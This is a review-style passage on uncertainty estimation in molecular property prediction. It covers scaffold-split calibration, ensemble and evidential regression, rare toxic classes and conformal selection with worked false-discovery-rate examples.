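Three studies from 2026 show how much this matters for accuracy. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) tested models based on fingerprints, which are lists of the small substructures in a molecule. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, used decision trees on fingerprints and a few other descriptors. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) includes results for hERG, a heart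 channel that drugs should not block. The table gives root mean squared errors in each dataset's own units:

| Property | Random split | Scaffold split | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 1.08 | 1.49 | 38% |
| Solvation energy | 1.70 | 3.11 | 83% |
| Lipophilicity, fingerprint model | 0.88 | 0.91 | 4% |
| Lipophilicity, Srivastava and Kassetty | 0.66 | 0.78 | 19% |
| hERG | 0.63 | 0.82 | 31% |

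Lipophilicity, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water, depends mostly on small local groups of atoms, which may explain why it carries over relatively well to new scaffolds.

Srivastava and Kassetty also measured coverage on lipophilicity with a 90% target. In the scaffold split they kept the trained model and the test molecules fixed, and changed only the calibration molecules:

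| Split and calibration molecules | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90.5% | 2.81 |
| Scaffold split, familiar scaffolds | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| Scaffold split, new scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 |

The model is more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so calibrating on them gives errors that are too small and intervals that are too narrow for new scaffolds. Calibrating on 428 molecules with new scaffolds restored the coverage, but a laboratory would have to measure those molecules first, and the intervals are still wide. For comparison, an interval that ignored the molecule altogether would be about 3.9 wide if lipophilicity were normally distributed.

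Coverage does not always fall on a new family of molecules. When Srivastava and Kassetty tested predictions of whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, coverage was above 90% even with calibration on familiar scaffolds. No theorem guaranteed that result, so a user could not have relied on it in advance.

Predicting the properties of molecules with truly different chemistry may be harder than a scaffold split suggests. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites 2024 work by Qianrong Guo, Saiveth Hernandez-Hernandez and Pedro Ballester, who found that scaffold splits still overestimate screening performance. Two molecules can have different scaffolds and still be very similar.

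Coverage can also vary within one library. *SpeedCP* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the threshold to a molecule's position in the network's internal space. The method was tested on QM9, a standard collection of small organic molecules, using a message-passing network trained on 1,000 molecules and calibrated on 500. It widened the intervals slightly where molecules were sparse, which kept coverage near 90% in every region.

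### Benchmarks of molecular uncertainty

In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) compared uncertainty methods on five regression datasets, using eight random splits and one scaffold split. Their message-passing methods included ensembles of 16, Monte Carlo dropout, networks that predict their own variance, and distance to the training molecules. They also fitted random forests and Gaussian processes to a network's internal vectors.

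No method was consistently best. The variance predicted by a single network had a rank correlation with the actual error of about 0.65 on lipophilicity values computed by a simple formula, but about 0.1 on measured lipophilicity. The quarter of predictions with the lowest predicted variance had an error 75% below average on the computed values, but above average on the measured ones. The measured values are harder to handle partly because they are noisy.

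The scaffold split worsened the ranking of errors only slightly but harmed calibration more. On the computed lipophilicity values, six message-passing methods had calibration errors several times larger than on any random split. Hirschfeld and colleagues recommended the random forest on internal vectors as a first choice but warned that results vary greatly between datasets.

The ensemble in this benchmark often underestimated its errors, partly because Hirschfeld and colleagues defined uncertainty as only the disagreement between its members and left out the noise in the data. Dropout intervals for numerical targets had the same fault.

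### Recalibrating an ensemble

*Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble of five message-passing networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance, and the ensemble combines these predictions with the usual formula. A further step fits the predicted variances to squared errors on held-out molecules.

This step uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. Suppose four molecules have predicted variances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and squared errors of 0.04, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.20. The middle two errors fall as the predicted variance rises, so the method replaces both with their average, and the corrected variances are 0.04, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.20. Apart from such ties, the order of the molecules stays the same. Recalibration therefore cannot improve a list of the most uncertain molecules,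 but it can improve an estimate of the probability that a molecule's property exceeds a threshold.

To measure calibration, Busk and colleagues use a counterpart of ECE. In each of $K$ bins of similar predicted uncertainty, they compare the predicted typical error, $s_k$, with the actual root mean squared error, $e_k$:

$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|s_k-e_k|}{s_k}$$

A value of 0.05 means that the predicted errors are off by 5% on average. The team predicted the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms, on QM9 and on PC9, a more varied collection of small molecules:

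| Trained on | Tested on | Mean absolute error (eV) | Average factor applied to variance | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | QM9 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.072 |
| PC9 | PC9 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 0.065 |
| QM9 | PC9 | 0.419 | 135 | 0.022 |
| PC9 | QM9 | 0.117 | 6.2 | 0.031 |

Within one dataset, the raw ensemble's variances were too large, and recalibration shrank them. This fits the signs of under-confidence that Vieira and colleagues saw on QM9. In the shift from QM9 to PC9, the error became about 40 times as large and the variances had to be multiplied by 135. A correction fitted on a random split of QM9 would have left the PC9 variances too small by a factor of several hundred.

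The low ENCE after the move to PC9 may be hard to reproduce on a new family of molecules. Busk and colleagues recalibrated with about 21,800 molecules that appear in both datasets and probably resembled the new ones. A laboratory starting on a new family seldom has that many for recalibration. The corrected uncertainties also varied less between molecules than in the random splits, and among the more confident predictions they no longer indicated which were most accurate.

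*Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* (Heid, McGill and colleagues, 2023) divides prediction error into noise in the data, model variance and model bias. Retraining the network changes the error from variance but not the error from bias. Heid and colleagues found ensembles reliable specifically for variance, so an ensemble can miss bias. For example, if two molecules differ only in their three-dimensional shape and the network's input omits shape, each member predicts the same value for both, and the members can agree with one another even when they are all wrong.

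Changing the type of graph network may not help much. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three types on computed lipophilicity and found that the choice had little effect on how the uncertainty methods ranked.

### Evidential regression

Evidential regression needs only one network. It is the counterpart for numerical targets of the Dirichlet models used in classification. The network outputs a prediction $\gamma$ and three positive numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the target. For $\alpha>1$,

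$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number $\nu$ acts like a pseudo-count.

The labels do not determine this split between aleatoric and epistemic variance, because the training likelihood depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+1/\nu)$. With $\alpha=3$, the pair $\nu=4$, $\beta=2$ gives an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 0.25. The pair $\nu=1$, $\beta=1.25$ fits every label equally well and gives the same total of 1.25, but each variance is 0.625. Only an extra penalty in the loss, which the designer chooses, favours one split over the other. The objection to the loss behind the Graph Posterior Network therefore applies here too.

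*Uncertainty calibration in molecular machine learning* (2026) compares evidential regression and deep ensembles on QM9 and on WS22, a collection of molecular geometries. The raw uncertainties of both methods were systematically miscalibrated, but simple corrections fixed this without retraining. In a simulation of choosing new training data, correcting the uncertainties reduced the number of points selected by over 20%, which would have saved thousands of reference calculations.

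That saving matters most for interatomic potentials. These networks predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them at each step of a simulation, and the program can switch to a slow quantum-mechanical calculation when the network is uncertain. Overestimating the uncertainty triggers unnecessary calculations, while underestimating it lets the simulation continue with wrong forces. The review *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) cites a study in which single-network methods did not consistently outperform ensembles for these potentials.

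Another approach corrects predictions using the measured values of similar training molecules. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion* applies this to an evidential network. The correction lowered the error for hERG by 5.5% on random splits and 7.7% on scaffold splits. For CDK2, an enzyme that cancer drugs target, it lowered the error by 7.9% on random splits and 6.6% on scaffold splits.

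### Toxic compounds and other rare classes

Many screening datasets have a rare class that matters more than the common one. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the coverage of such classes with a 90% target, averaging ten random splits. These are the results for a random forest on fingerprints:

| Dataset | Share of rare class | Rare-class coverage, one threshold | Rare-class coverage, separate thresholds | Labels per set, one and separate |
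|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 / 1.23 |
| BBBP (blood–brain barrier) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 / 1.26 |
| Tox21 (a cell-stress test) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 / 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxicity in trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 / 1.75 |

As with fraud, a single threshold can meet its overall coverage target and still cover too little of the rare class. On ClinTox, labelling every compound "not toxic" would give 92% coverage. On BBBP, a graph convolutional network covered 63.3% of the rare class, no better than the random forest. The problem also appeared on scaffold splits.

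Separate thresholds correct the coverage but leave many compounds undecided. On ClinTox, the prediction sets contain an average of 1.75 labels, so about three quarters of the compounds get both labels if no sets are empty. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov calculate that sending such compounds to the laboratory turns a net loss into a net gain. Their calculation uses assumed costs, with a wrong confident prediction costing ten times as much as a test.

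In neighbouring research on predicting drug–drug interactions, only 4 of 60 studies mentioned uncertainty or calibration, according to the review *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*.

### Conformal selection

A chemist with a shortlist wants to know how many of its candidates lack the desired property. Conformal selection, a method by Jin and Candès, limits the expected share of such candidates on the shortlist, called the false discovery rate.

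The method needs $n$ calibration molecules with known activity that took no part in training. In the version that Jin and Candès recommend when the cutoff for "active" is known, and leaving ties aside, each candidate $j$ gets a p-value:

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{inactive calibration molecules that score above } j\}}{n+1}$$

A low p-value means that few inactive molecules look as promising as the candidate. For any fixed cutoff $t$, the probability that a candidate is inactive and still has $p_j\le t$ is at most $t$. This is because, among the candidate and the $n$ calibration molecules, at most $t(n+1)$ are inactive and rank high enough among the inactive ones to get a p-value of $t$ or less, and each of the $n+1$ molecules was equally likely to be the candidate.

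With $m$ candidates, we therefore expect at most $mt$ false picks. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that uses this bound to select candidates. The user chooses $q$, the share of false picks they accept. The procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$, then selects the $k$ candidates with the smallest p-values.

Here is an example with 99 calibration molecules, five candidates and $q=0.2$:

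| Candidate | Inactive molecules that score higher | p-value | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 8 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| C | 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | 20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| E | 45 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

C is the last candidate to meet its cutoff, so the list is A, B and C. B is included even though it misses its own cutoff, because C's cutoff of 0.12 applies to the whole list. We therefore expect at most 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 false picks, which is a fifth of the three candidates listed. With $q=0.1$, the cutoffs are half as large and only A remains.

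The data determine $k$, so the full proof takes more work. Jin and Candès show that the expected share of false picks is at most $q$ if the calibration and test molecules are independent draws from the same distribution, and extend the result to random samples from a fixed library.

On the HIV molecules, they trained a small neural network on fingerprints and averaged 100 random splits:

| Limit on false picks | Measured share | Active molecules found | Average length of list |
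|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 27 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

About 97% of random picks would have been false. But the strictest list contained fewer than one in twelve of the active molecules, so a chemist who wants most of them must accept many false picks. Jin and Candès also tested 30,060 drug-protein pairs, with a different activity cutoff for each protein, and the average share of false picks again stayed within the limit.

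In *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 15 datasets that the drug company Merck released for a competition. They report that it found more suitable compounds than an earlier Merck procedure, with less computation. They used only the earlier compounds, not the later ones Merck had set aside as a test set, so the results do not show how well the method works as the compounds a company studies change over time.

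### When the limit on false picks fails

Srivastava and Kassetty tried conformal selection on their scaffold split, with a 20% limit on the average share of false picks. That share was 30% when they calibrated on familiar scaffolds and 17% when they calibrated on new ones. But calibrating on new scaffolds shrank the average list from 45 molecules to 16 and left a third of the lists empty.

An empty list counts as having no false picks, which lowers the average share of false picks. With a 10% limit and calibration on new scaffolds, two thirds of the lists were empty and the average share was 14%, which is compatible with the limit given the small number of runs. But 46% of all the molecules picked were inactive. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) also stresses that existing methods mainly control an average over many possible lists, while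 a chemist has only one.

The limit can also fail if hits are rarer in the new library than in the calibration set. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, gives the worst case for large samples as

$$r\,\min\{1,\;q/p\},$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the shares of inactive molecules in the calibration set and in the new library. Company archives often contain a high share of successes. If 20% of the archive and 80% of the library are inactive, a 10% limit can allow 40% false picks. The cause is the division by $n+1$ in the p-value. When only a fifth of the calibration molecules are inactive, no p-value can be much above 0.2, so inactive candidates pass a given cutoff about five times as often as they should.

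Dividing by the number of inactive calibration molecules plus one removes this problem, provided inactive molecules score alike in both collections. It also raises the smallest possible p-value, which sets a minimum length for any non-empty list. With 999 inactive calibration molecules, 100,000 candidates and a 10% limit, the list must be empty or contain at least 1,000 molecules. If the library has only 300 active molecules, at least 70% of any such list is inactive, so the method must return an empty list at least six times out of seven to keep its guarantee.

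A random labelled sample from the new library protects against changes in both the share of hits and the scores of inactive molecules. Choi shows that calibrating on this sample alone keeps the guarantee, though a small sample may contain few hits.

Some chemists choose candidates by another rule and want reliable prediction intervals for those candidates. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops conformal prediction sets whose coverage holds for selected candidates, including those picked by conformal selection.

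### Does uncertainty find more hits?

A laboratory with a fixed budget does not need a rule for the length of the list. It needs the best possible picks. Srivastava and Kassetty tested this on lipophilicity by selecting 124 of 832 molecules with new scaffolds. They counted a molecule as a hit if its value was in roughly the top fifth of the training data. The numbers of hits below follow from their published rates:

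| Rule | Hits among 124 picks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27 |
| Highest prediction | 76 |
| Highest prediction, after removing the widest 20% of intervals | 73 |
| Highest prediction, after removing the 20% with most ensemble disagreement | 73 |
| Highest prediction, after removing the 20% least like the training molecules | 75 |
| Highest lower end of the interval | 55 |

None of the filters helped. A molecule with a high but uncertain prediction can still be a better choice to test than one with a middling prediction that is more certain. Conformal calibration doesn't affect the filter based on interval width, because it widens every interval by the same amount and keeps their order.

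When the budget was only 5% of the candidates, or about 42 molecules, removing unfamiliar molecules did raise the share of hits, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Unfamiliar molecules near the top of the ranking were hits 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the others, as we would expect if their predictions included more overestimates. Srivastava and Kassetty treat this gain as a hypothesis because they tried 60 combinations of filter and budget. Their ensemble had only three members and used decision trees, so a graph network might behave differently.

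All of these comparisons are retrospective, meaning that the researchers hid some existing measurements from the model. Such tests can check coverage and false picks without new experiments, but they cannot include molecules that nobody has made.

Some projects have tested the predictions in the laboratory. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues used a message-passing network to choose compounds for antibiotic tests and found halicin, which kills several drug-resistant bacteria. They chose candidates mainly by predicted activity, so the discovery is stronger evidence that the network ranks compounds well than that its uncertainty estimates are reliable.

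*Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens* (Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to docking, a computer calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein. Docking is too slow for libraries of billions of compounds, so the team docked one million compounds, trained a classifier on the results and used conformal prediction to decide which of the remaining compounds to dock. Laboratory tests of some of the top compounds found molecules that bind to the target proteins. The classifier was not a graph network, and its conformal guarantee covered docking scores, not binding in the laboratory.
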